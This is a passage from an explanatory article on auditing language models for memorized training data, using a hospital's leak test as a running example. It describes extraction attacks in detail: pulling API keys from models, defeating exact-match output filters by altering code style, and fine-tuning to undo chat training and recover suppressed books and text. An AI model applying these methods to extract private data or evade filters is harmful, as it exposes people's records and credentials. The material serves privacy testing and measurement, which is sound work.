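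Popular books raise another difficulty. Reviews and fan pages repeat their characters' names, so a model may supply a name correctly without having trained on the novel. Where a vendor provides log-probabilities, Ravichander and colleagues themselves recommend methods based on them. On one open model, such membership inference scores flagged extracts with 97–99.5% precision, against 64–76% for the probes. The probes also require a passage to hide words in. The hospital could use them on its own leaflet, but they don't directly help with a stranger's phone number that the model prints unprompted.

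### Real and invented keys

Passwords and keys look like the best case for an outside tester because they are long and hard to guess. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied API keys, the password-like strings that software sends to identify a paying customer of an online service. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish these keys in their code. The researchers used three kinds of filter to discard invented keys.

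The format filter checks that a candidate has the right opening characters, alphabet and length for its provider. The entropy filter looks for stretches with too little variety. For every window of eight consecutive characters, it computes

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the window taken up by character c. Eight different characters give 3 bits, while "abababab" gives 1. The filter rejects a key if any window falls below a threshold, which ranges from 1.2 to 1.9 bits depending on the provider. The repetition filter rejects a key if any run of four characters occurs more than twice. It catches "abcdabcdabcd", which passes the entropy filter because every window has 2 bits.

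All three filters detect badly made invented keys, but a well-made one passes because real keys also look like random strings in the right format. In one comparison, the entropy and repetition filters discarded none of the 170 real keys, but they raised the share of real keys among the candidates only from 6.2% to 6.9%.

For their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues collected 500 valid keys, 100 from each of five providers, and fine-tuned three open-weight models on code that contained them, so that they could check every candidate key against the list. Their best set-ups recovered on average between 35 and 49 of each provider's 100 keys, depending on the model. Most candidates were still false. In the main comparison, the share of candidates that were real ranged from about 2% for OpenAI keys to 24% for Google keys. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on small datasets containing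 these keys, the recovery rates do not show how often a commercial model has memorized a key from the web.

The researchers also tested three live systems: Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They show six keys, at least one from each system, with the middle of each key masked. To confirm the keys, they searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a public match for every one. For ethical reasons, they did not try to use any of the keys.

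If the keys are as random as they look, the matches all but rule out independent invention. The researchers attribute them to memorization, the most natural explanation, but do not report whether the systems could search the web or when the matching pages first appeared. A key might be a dummy from a tutorial, in which case it would be real training text but exposing it would be harmless. The matches are good evidence that someone with text-only access can get a model to output strings that exist in public code. They are weaker evidence that all six came from the weights, and they do not show whether any of the keys worked.

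### Asking the person or the issuer

A tester can ask the organization that would hold the original record whether the model's output is real. A hospital can check whether a name and number belong to one of its patients, and the company that issues an access key can usually tell whether it ever existed. The tester should not try out a key or call a stranger named in the output, since using somebody else's key may be unlawful and a call about a hospital letter could disclose private information.

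A confirmed match between a name and a phone number is much stronger evidence than a working number alone. In the country with 100 million possible numbers, a randomly invented number has a 40% chance of reaching somebody but only a one in 100 million chance of reaching the patient named beside it. But a match shows only that the details are true. The model may have memorized them, inferred them from a near-identical number in the prompt, or retrieved them through a search.

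Text that is false or outdated may still come from training data, which contains errors, old phone numbers and dummy keys. If a key's issuer has no record of it, the model may have invented the key or memorized it from a tutorial whose writer made it up.

### Switching off search and memory

To test whether the number came from web search, an attached file or stored memory, the tester can remove all three and start a new conversation. If the number still appears in repeated trials, those sources are a less likely explanation. If it disappears, the tester should turn search back on and see whether it returns, because random sampling can also make a number appear in some trials and not others.

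The customer has to trust that the switches work as described, and a chat app may have different defaults from the programming interface.

Memory can mislead a tester because it can store guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models that build up profiles of their users. In a pilot with several rounds of conversation, nine of them added inferred details at a roughly steady rate of about 5 to 15 per round. The five models that accumulated details fastest removed only 0.4–5% of them. An invented detail can therefore return in a later conversation as part of the input, and ten matching answers from the same account may all repeat one guess.

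### Agreement across repeated answers

When a model repeatedly gives the same answer, this shows only that it assigns one continuation a high probability. Testers may take the repetition as a sign of memorization, because two nine-digit numbers made up at random would almost never match. But a model could also repeat a placeholder like "John Doe", and greedy decoding makes almost any answer repeat. Differing answers don't rule out memorization either, since a memorized number with a low probability won't appear in most replies.

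Stable falsehoods can also come from training itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer. If a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and then rightly names Everest as the highest mountain, training reinforces the whole text, including the claim about Arizona.

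The researchers collected false statements that six open models had produced during such training and tracked how often the models later picked them in multiple-choice questions. On average, recall rose by 4.83 percentage points for statements that training had reinforced and by 0.17 points for comparable statements from questions outside the training set. The models recalled statements they had immediately retracted almost as well as the others. They also became less likely to choose "none of the above", by 7.23 points on average. A further round of training did not make them forget the false statements.

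The effect is modest, and picking an option in a quiz is not the same as writing a falsehood unprompted, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge. But they also found that the models became more likely to generate the reinforced falsehoods. A model's weights can therefore hold a "fact" that no person wrote and no collected document contains. If a managed model gives the same phone number in ten fresh conversations, the number may be an invention stored in the weights. The experiments did not involve phone numbers, so nobody knows how common that would be.

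### A number that kept coming back

In August 2026, an angry customer of an online pharmacy wrote to Fernando, a Spanish engineer, to demand a refund. Google's Gemini Flash had given her his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that at least eight people had contacted Fernando by October, looking for a bicycle shop, a car wash and other businesses. When he could find out which model had given his number, it was usually Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given it to a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant. An earlier Gizmodo (2026) report on similar cases called it an assumption that such numbers come from training data.

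Fernando can confirm that the number is real and that it belongs to none of these businesses. So the model did not correctly recall the pharmacy's number, but it may have memorized his number from another page and attached it to the wrong name.

Pure chance is a poor explanation. Even if chatbots had sent ten million callers to random numbers among 100 million, the odds that anybody would receive eight or more of the calls are only about 1 in 45,000. Fernando came to doubt that a hallucination would keep producing his number, but a model does not generate all digits with equal probability, and the number came up for unrelated businesses, as a placeholder like "John Doe" might. It could be a number that the model tends to make up, perhaps because training reinforced it, or it could equally be one that the model memorized from a page with many copies.

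The ChatGPT case suggests a source that both vendors' systems share, such as a public web page, though one case is weak evidence. Finding such a page would not show whether the chatbots had memorized the text or retrieved it by web search, because the published account does not establish whether they searched the web in those conversations. Repeating the questions today with search switched off might not resolve this, because Google may have retired the Flash model that answered in August.

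Google could search its training data for Fernando's number and check its logs, if it still has them, to see whether the model got it from a search result. Fernando and an outside tester can do neither, so they cannot tell whether the model memorized the number, invented it or retrieved it from a search.

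## What a test that finds nothing shows

Suppose the hospital's tester sends the managed model 3,000 requests and no reply leaks patient data. How reassuring this is depends on how the tester chose the requests and whether the test could have found a leak.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face a similar question when a new operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a formula credited to Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

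The formula takes one step to derive. If each request independently leaks with probability q, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 replies with no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also compatible with 1,000 leaks in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to one leak in a million, the tester would need three million such replies.

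The calculation assumes independent trials. A tester who sends 30 prompts 100 times each learns a lot about those prompts but little about others. Counting each prompt as one trial gives an upper limit of about 10% for the share of prompts that readily leak. With greedy decoding, the repeats add nothing because the reply is always the same.

The tester must also recognize every leak. The automatic search by Nasr and colleagues found only 70 of 150 web passages in ChatGPT's output. If the hospital's checking software missed the same share of leaks, the leak rate could be as high as 0.21% even if the software found none in 3,000 replies.

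Finally, the limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test, sent to the same version of the model. If the tester used ordinary requests from hospital staff, the limit covers accidental leaks in ordinary work.

### Attackers choose their prompts

An attacker chooses prompts rather than drawing them at random. Suppose one prompt in a million leaks a patient's record half the time and the others never do. A test with 3,000 random prompts would almost certainly find no leaks, and its upper limit of 0.1% on the average leak rate would be correct, since the true average is one leak in two million requests. But an attacker who knows the leaking prompt would need about two tries to get the record.

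In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They measured each prompt's probability of producing a bad reply and found that much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to a larger number of prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

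With this method, a tester can anticipate a failure that has not yet occurred in any reply. However, Jones and colleagues studied behaviour such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, not data leaks, and they used log-probabilities in most experiments. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is false if an attacker changes tactics in response to replies.

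### How many tries a passage takes

For a known passage, the tester can estimate how many tries it would take to extract it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if there is a probability of at least p that n independent tries with its prefix will produce the exact suffix at least once.

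Let p_z be the chance that a single try succeeds. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Setting this to at least p and solving for n gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

In one example, Pythia 12B completes a passage in 16.2% of tries. An attacker would need about six tries on average, and 17 to be 95% sure of getting it. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 tries to be 95% sure. A tester who stopped after 3,000 would miss the passage 74% of the time.

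Greedy decoding never extracts the 16.2% passage, however often the tester tries. The greedy reply matches the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token is only the second most likely, so greedy decoding picks a different one and the rest of the reply diverges from the original. Random sampling sometimes picks the correct token, after which every correct token is the most likely one.

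Greedy decoding often misses text that random sampling can extract. On 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, but 9.04% were extractable by random sampling with unlimited tries. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy results can also rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more under random sampling for any given number of tries.

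The greedy extraction rate can overstate what a user will see in only a few tries. If a passage counts only when it is at least 50% likely to appear, sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes about 17 tries per passage to match the greedy rate. A vendor that reports the greedy rate may also understate what a persistent attacker can get with many more tries.

With enough tries, a model might also produce a passage it never memorized. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. Even with 500,000 tries per passage, only 0.3% of the unseen emails were at least 90% likely to appear, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The comparison is somewhat loose because the unseen emails came from a spam collection and the training emails from Enron, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to style alone.

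Repeated sampling also exposes other rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. With one greedy reply per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A single reply can therefore reveal little about what a model will eventually produce, though this study measured harmful answers rather than leaks.

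### What sampling costs without log-probabilities

With log-probabilities, a tester can calculate p_z from one query. A customer with text-only access has to pay for many replies to estimate it. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), a tester needs about 300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a passage that appears in 1% of replies. Measuring a probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000.

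Those figures are for one passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* starts a new test passage every ten characters, which yields about 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* alone. At 300 replies per passage, a text-only tester would need 8.1 million requests. If each request cost one cent, the test would cost $81,000, and it would still miss most passages that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reproducing in any one reply.

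A test needs fewer tries to find memorized text if it also accepts near-exact copies. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that the open model Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%. Counting two close variants as well raised this to 35.8%, which cuts the tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one match from 20 to 7.

Some estimates take less computation, but customers can rarely use them. The beam search named in the study's title keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. It takes about as much computation as generating 20 replies but needs the model's token scores. Angell and colleagues can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies by altering the model's internal activations to make bad replies more common, then correcting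 for the change. Their method requires access to those activations.

A test can miss most memorized text even with 100,000 tries per passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorized if it was more probable than any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the novel was in passages with at least a 95% chance of being extracted word for word in 100,000 tries each.

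Some of the remaining passages are practically impossible to extract. If each request has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing a passage, a tester sending a thousand requests per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract it. For a hospital worried about leaks, text this hard to extract matters much less than text an attacker could get in an afternoon. However, the probabilities hold only for the prompts in the study, and a different prompt might make the same passage easier to extract.

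### Expected queries as a security level

Liu and colleagues turn the number of tries into a security level, much as cryptographers do for passwords and keys. An interface is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected set of texts if extracting any protected passage of at least l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ queries on average. If p* is the highest chance of extracting any protected passage in one try, then

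b = −log₂ p*.

Each additional unit of b doubles the expected number of queries. The table applies both measures to a single passage.

| Chance per try | Expected tries | Tries for 95% certainty | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 6 | 17 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 13.3 |

The passage most likely to leak determines the level for the whole set. If 9,999 of the hospital's letters each had a one in a billion chance of leaking and one letter had a 16.2% chance, b would be 2.6. An average over all the letters would hide the risk to that one letter.

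An attacker who will accept any of the protected passages has an easier task. With M protected passages, b can fall by up to log₂ M. If b is 20 for each passage, extracting a particular one takes about a million queries. With 1,024 passages, b for extracting any one of them is only guaranteed to be at least 10, or about a thousand queries.

To estimate b, Liu and colleagues run the model over the protected text and record the rank r of each correct token among the model's candidate tokens. They assume an attacker can change top-k and temperature at every step. Keeping only the r most likely tokens gives the correct one a probability of at most 1/r, because it is the least likely token left. Multiplying these fractions gives an upper limit for the whole passage. For the Pythia passage, one correct token has rank 2 and the others have rank 1, so the limit is 50%, compared with the 16.2% that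 Hayes and colleagues calculated for one setting.

The estimator needs the protected text and, at each position, the rank or probability of the correct token. Ideally the tester can see the scores for every token in the vocabulary, not only the top 20. A customer of GPT-6 Astra gets none of these scores. The researchers used open models, not commercial interfaces. The vendor could run the estimator on a sample of letters if the hospital agreed to share them.

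The upper limit applies to prompts that use the original preceding text. The researchers found that extensively optimized prompts barely did better, which supports using the original text but does not rule out a better prompt.

### Why differential privacy and membership tests cannot replace extraction tests

A vendor might try to back up a clean result by pointing to differential privacy or to membership inference tests that failed. Liu and colleagues, who consider both poor stand-ins for extraction risk, support this view with proofs and experiments. Let p₀ be the chance of producing the text without help from the trained model, for example by sampling from a model that never saw it, and p₁ the chance with the trained model. An earlier result that they cite limits p₁ under differential privacy:

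p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

A strict privacy guarantee does not ensure that a text is hard to extract. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a tester's advantage in telling whether the text was in the training data is at most 5%. But if the text is a stock phrase with p₀ = 50%, the formula still allows p₁ = 52.5%, so an attacker may need only two tries.

Training can make a passage detectably more likely even when the passage remains hard to extract. If training raises the probability of a passage from one in a billion to one in a million, a tester with log-probabilities and a good comparison model may easily detect the thousandfold increase, but an attacker would still need about a million queries to extract the passage.

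The formal proofs show that the upper limit on extraction risk is higher than the upper limit on membership risk whenever p₀ is more than one third. An upper limit is the most risk a guarantee allows. The actual risk may be far lower, so these proofs alone do not show how real models behave. The argument does not depend on them, because cases like the stock phrase are enough to show that the two risks differ.

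For a patient's record, a loose guarantee is a bigger concern than a stock phrase. With ε = 8 and p₀ at one in a million, the formula allows a p₁ of about 0.3%, which corresponds to roughly 340 tries on average.

The researchers also compared four membership signals with extraction risk on a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron emails. The two signals that use the model's own probabilities for the text tracked extraction risk fairly well. The other two, which use a compression program or a second model to adjust for how predictable the text is anyway, tracked it less well. The signal based on a second model detected membership best but predicted extraction worst. A vendor that reports only weak membership signals has therefore not shown that training data is hard to extract from its model.

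Differentially private fine-tuning reduced extraction in their experiments, but lowering ε did not reduce it by orders of magnitude, and the effect was weakest for passages of ten tokens, about the length of a name and phone number. On a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, chat training followed by training against verbatim reproduction reduced the share of book passages extractable within about four billion expected queries (b = 32) from 20% to 0.4%. Also limiting access to token probabilities reduced it to 0.03%. These experiments used small models, and nobody has published the same comparison for a current commercial one.

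### The power of a test

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a leak that exists. Suppose the model outputs one of the hospital's 20,000 letters in 1 of 10,000 tries when given the right prefix. The tester picks 2,000 letters at random and tries each 3,000 times, for a total of six million requests. The chance of picking the right letter is 10%, and the chance of extracting it in 3,000 tries is 26%, so the power is 2.6% and the test would miss the leak more than 97% of the time.

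In this calculation, the tester has a list of texts to look for and the opening of each one, which customers often lack. Liu and colleagues found that the suffix was more probable after the text that originally preceded it than after an empty prompt or the repeated-word prompt once used on ChatGPT. If a letter entered the training data as part of a longer document, the hospital may not have the text that came before it.

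Angell and colleagues found that small changes to a request's wording, made without hostile intent, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If leaks behave the same way, a tester could learn little about one wording from 10,000 leak-free replies to another.

Some tests cannot find anything because of their design. Cooper and colleagues propose comparing a suspected training passage with N similar texts that the model has certainly never seen. The passage's p-value is

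(1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

With 50 unseen texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. A tester who accepts a false-positive rate of at most 1% will never report memorization, even if the model can reproduce the passage perfectly. Reaching a p-value of 1% requires at least 99 unseen texts.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a test on a case where the answer is known to be yes. Before the hospital relies on a test that finds none of its letters, it should run the same test on text that the model has surely memorized. If the test doesn't find that text either, its failure to find the letters is very weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized them.

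In Ahmed and colleagues' study of whole books, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused a plain request to continue a famous book, although both had memorized parts of it. A tester who used only that kind of request on a private letter would have found nothing in either model, whether or not it had memorized the letter. Refusals and filters can therefore make a test come back clean even when the model has memorized the text.

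Choosing a control is hard because a book that one model can recite may be unavailable from another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B memorized almost all of *1984*, but that most of the 14 models in the study did not memorize most of the 200 books. Several short, very famous passages in the public domain are a safer control than one novel, and they are less likely to trigger a copyright filter.

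Using famous passages as controls also makes the test look more powerful than it is. If the model has a 50% chance of reproducing a passage on each try, it will do so at least once in five tries 97% of the time, but it would almost never reproduce a letter with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per try. The hospital therefore also needs controls that are about as hard to extract as its letters, and an outsider seldom knows of any.

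Where the vendor sells fine-tuning, the hospital can create its own controls. It can fine-tune a copy of the model on invented letters, some of them repeated more often than others, and see which ones the procedure recovers. The result applies to that copy and may not carry over to text from the vendor's original training. (Canaries, random strings planted in the data, work in a similar way and have error rates of their own.)

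The number of controls also matters. If the tester recovers all of 20 control passages, the 95% upper limit on the share the procedure would miss is still 14%, and that limit applies only to passages like the controls. The checking software needs a separate control. The tester can insert known patient text into copies of some replies and count how often the software detects it.

### Wording a clean result

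Medical reviewers have long dealt with statements like "no serious adverse effects were seen." The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the researchers' detection methods were, how many patients they studied and for how long. Readers of a leak test can likewise ask how thorough its detection method was, how many requests it included and what period it covered.

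"The model does not leak patient data" claims far too much after 3,000 requests. "The model was not trained on our letters" is worse, because models do not memorize everything they train on, and a tester cannot extract everything they memorize. The hospital could instead write something like this:

From 1 to 4 December, the hospital sent the model 3,000 requests drawn at random from staff requests in November. It used the programming interface, with web search and memory switched off. No reply contained 50 or more consecutive tokens from the hospital's 20,000 archived letters, except text that was already in the request. If future requests are similar and the model stays the same, the rate of such leaks is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The checking software recognized all 40 letters that the tester inserted into copies of replies. The model refused 60 requests. The hospital did not test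 deliberate attacks, shorter passages or paraphrases.

The hospital counts the 60 refusals as clean replies when it estimates how often the whole service leaks. The statement gives the number of refusals separately because they are not evidence about what the weights contain.

This test used ordinary requests, so it did not need a famous passage as a control. A test that tries to extract particular letters needs one, and its report should include how many control passages the tester recovered, the number of tries per letter, and the total cost. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for leaving out what its experiments cost, since how realistic the threat is depends partly on the cost of extracting a text. When a test finds nothing, the cost helps show how determined an attacker the test represents.

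For a targeted test, the formula from Hayes and colleagues gives the chance that the test would have extracted a given text. Suppose the tester sent the first 50 tokens of each of 100 letters 300 times and never got the next 50 tokens. The hospital can then write that the test had at least a 95% chance of extracting any given continuation if it appeared in 1% or more of replies to its prompt. The claim does not cover letters the tester did not try, other prompts, or continuations that appear less often.

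## How refusals, filters and updates hide what the model has stored

Suppose a former employee posted a discharge letter on a public web page, and the vendor's model memorized it. A tester sends the model the letter's first 50 tokens and gets a refusal instead of the next 50. The letter is still in the weights, but something kept it out of the reply.

### From request to reply

An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model. If the filter classifies the request as an attempt to get private data, the service refuses without running the model, so the refusal doesn't show whether the model has stored that data.

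A request that gets through goes into a chat format, with the system prompt before the user's message and a marker for the model's turn after it. The rest of the letter came directly after its opening on the web page, but in the chat format the model's turn comes next, and the most likely text there is an answer, such as a summary or an offer to help. Nasr and colleagues give this as one reason why older extraction methods don't carry over to chatbots in their 2025 follow-up.

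Training can also stop the model from reproducing the letter. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a plain-language account of the 2023 attack, OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes training the model not to emit its training data. Chat training also suppresses memorized text in other models. Nasr and colleagues sent short snippets from Wikipedia to two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B. In the version without chat training, 4.11% of the output tokens were part of 50-token passages that also appeared in the researchers' collection of web text, compared with none in the chat version.

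An output filter checks what the model has written. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with the stop reason "RECITATION", along with a book's title and the start and end positions of the match. This is more informative to a tester than an ordinary refusal because it suggests that the model had begun to reproduce the book.

The tester sees only the reply, but its form gives some clues.

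| Where the letter gets lost | Typical sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | An error code or fixed refusal, the same on every try | An account limit or a technical fault |
| Chat format and system prompt | A summary of the letter or a question about it | The model never memorized the letter |
| Training to refuse | A refusal whose wording varies, with an occasional exception | Instructions in the system prompt |
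| Training not to copy | A paraphrase | The model inferred the content from the prompt |
| Output filter | An empty reply, or one that stops mid-sentence | The reply reached its length limit |

Testing with an invented letter helps to tell these apart. If the service also refuses to continue an invented letter in the same style, it is probably reacting to the type of request. If it continues the invented letter but repeatedly cuts off the real one, a filter has probably matched the real text. That would be a reason to suspect that the real letter is in the weights, even though the tester never saw it in the output.

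A working filter is still real protection if the hospital only wants to know what an ordinary user can get out of the service.

### Exact-match filters and altered copies

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an early output filter of this kind, which users could turn on to block suggestions that matched public code for roughly 150 characters or more. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested it on a famous function from the video game *Quake*. When they gave Copilot the function's opening, it stopped before completing the function. When they changed the style of the opening, for example by translating the variable names into French, Copilot completed the function in that style. The filter didn't block this version because the characters no longer matched the public code, even though the logic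 was the same.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so the researchers built a stricter one for open models. Before the model adds each token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence of n tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. When the filter includes every training sequence, the model cannot output an exact copy of any n-token sequence from that data.

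The models still produced close copies. They swapped "and" for "&", changed punctuation or misspelled a word, then continued the memorized text. In a sense the filter caused this, because it removed only the token that would have completed a match and left the next most likely one available.

Suppose a filter blocks every run of ten words that appears in the hospital's letters. If the model changes every tenth word of a 300-word letter, no copied run is longer than nine words, so the filter blocks nothing and the model outputs the other 270 words unchanged. A shorter limit would catch more copies, but it would also block common phrases such as "please contact your doctor if".

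Filters that block only long exact matches are a particular problem for personal data. "Anna Berg, born 3 May 1961, multiple sclerosis, tel. 555 0142" has about 60 characters, so a filter with a 150-character minimum would let an exact copy through.

Rare text can also be missing from the filter. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues stored only sequences that occur more than once in the training data, which cut the filter for an 800-gigabyte dataset from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. This was reasonable because models mostly memorize repeated text, but the smaller filter would not include a letter that appears only once.

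Current commercial filters may well accept looser matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* lists input filters, chat training, system prompts and output filters among AI companies' safeguards, and Gemini's stop reason shows that Google checked at least Gemini 2.5 Pro's output against known books. But a customer can't tell from the stop reason how long or exact a match has to be, or whether the filter works every time. *Sapiens* was among the books that triggered the filter, yet a fine-tuned copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro still reproduced 445 consecutive words from the book.

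The study infers from the stop reason that Google keeps copies of these books in the software that serves the model. That is possible, but a filter can also use compact fingerprints of the text, as Ippolito and colleagues' filter did.

### Fine-tuning as a probe

Fine-tuning can undo some of a model's chat training and reveal what that training hid. Nasr and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, and also tested GPT-4, for which OpenAI gave them special research access.

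The researchers prepared 1,000 training examples. In each one, the user's message was the first four to six tokens of a document and the model's correct answer was the whole document. The model learned from these to continue a text instead of replying to it. They then gave it 1,000 five-token snippets from Wikipedia and searched its output for 50-token passages that appeared in their web collection but not in the fine-tuning examples.

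They made one set of examples from public documents in The Pile and another from passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT with the repeated-word prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to memorized passages.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on public documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
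| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a thousand short examples cost $3. The researchers excluded those examples from their count of passages, and the examples could hardly have taught the model so much other text, so the passages must already have been in its weights.

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned model on particular passages. They gave it the openings of strings that they knew ChatGPT had memorized and had left out of the fine-tuning data. It continued more than 75% of them exactly for 50 tokens. For excerpts from published books, the figure was about 4%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those excerpts were in the training data, so the model may be able to complete a higher share of the ones that were.

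The Llama 2 results show that this probe also misses memorized text. Fine-tuning raised the chat version from zero to 1.44%, but the version that never had chat training reached 4.11%. A letter that a fine-tuned model doesn't produce may still be in the weights.

A hospital that wants to use this probe should fine-tune on public documents and keep its own letters out of the examples. Training on the letters would put them into the fine-tuned copy, so their appearance in its output would not show that the original model had memorized them. The hospital should also run the same test on letters written after the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have memorized those, so the share that match shows how often the test gives a false positive. The result applies to the weights beneath the copy and does not show how easily someone could get the text from the ordinary chat service.

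OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning, so its customers will soon be unable to use this probe.

### Novels from plot summaries

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used fine-tuning on a larger scale. The researchers cut novels and other books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a summary back into the original excerpt.

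The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, none of which was in the fine-tuning data of the model being tested. For 30 books, the models were fine-tuned on other works by the same author, and for the other 51, only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The models received a summary of each book excerpt and wrote 100 versions of the excerpt.

The main score, book memorization coverage, counts every run of at least five words that appears in both a reply and the book. The software first removes any five-word sequence that also occurs in the summary and discards what remains if it is shorter than five words. It then pools the matches from all replies:

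coverage = words of the book that lie in at least one remaining match / |B|,

where |B| is the number of words in the book.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.24% on books by the same author and 48.54% on books by other authors. The longest runs were more than 400 words.

The researchers varied the fine-tuning data to find out what caused the increase. Results were similar to Murakami's for five other pairs of authors and for Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels. Synthetic stories had a much weaker effect. The next table compares synthetic stories with Murakami's novels for one test book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. "Longest run" means the longest exact match in a single reply.

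| Model | Coverage, synthetic stories | Longest run, synthetic stories | Coverage, Murakami | Longest run, Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18 words | 72.3% | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 64 words | 70.8% | 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 90 words | 50.6% | 244 words |

The study also tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released both with and without chat training. The version without chat training reached 92% coverage and runs of up to 2,680 words. With chat training, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised it back to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern matches what Nasr and colleagues found, but with a different task and much longer passages.

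### Cooper's objections

Cooper, who co-wrote both papers by Nasr and colleagues, agrees in a September 2026 reply that fine-tuning can reveal text from earlier training. Cooper also finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in commercial models. Cooper mainly disputes the coverage score and what the study concludes from it, not the longest matches.

Cooper objects to both the five-word minimum and the pooling of replies. With 100 replies per excerpt, each model writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. If a phrase such as "two cups on the table" appears in one reply and six times in the book, all six places count as memorized in the score.

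The prompts are another problem because the summaries in them contain the characters' names, the order of events and some of the original wording. GPT-4o also had a system prompt, which the paper doesn't mention, telling it to use every sentence of the summary in order. If the summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a good writer could easily produce "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book. The software removes only unbroken five-word overlaps with the summary, so it would count this sentence as memorized.

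Cooper proposes repeating the whole procedure with books published after the models were trained. Any coverage on those books would be a false positive. The synthetic stories can't replace this control because they change the fine-tuning data but not the test book, which the model has probably seen. Cooper also points out that the study calls the synthetic results "near-zero extraction", although GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%.

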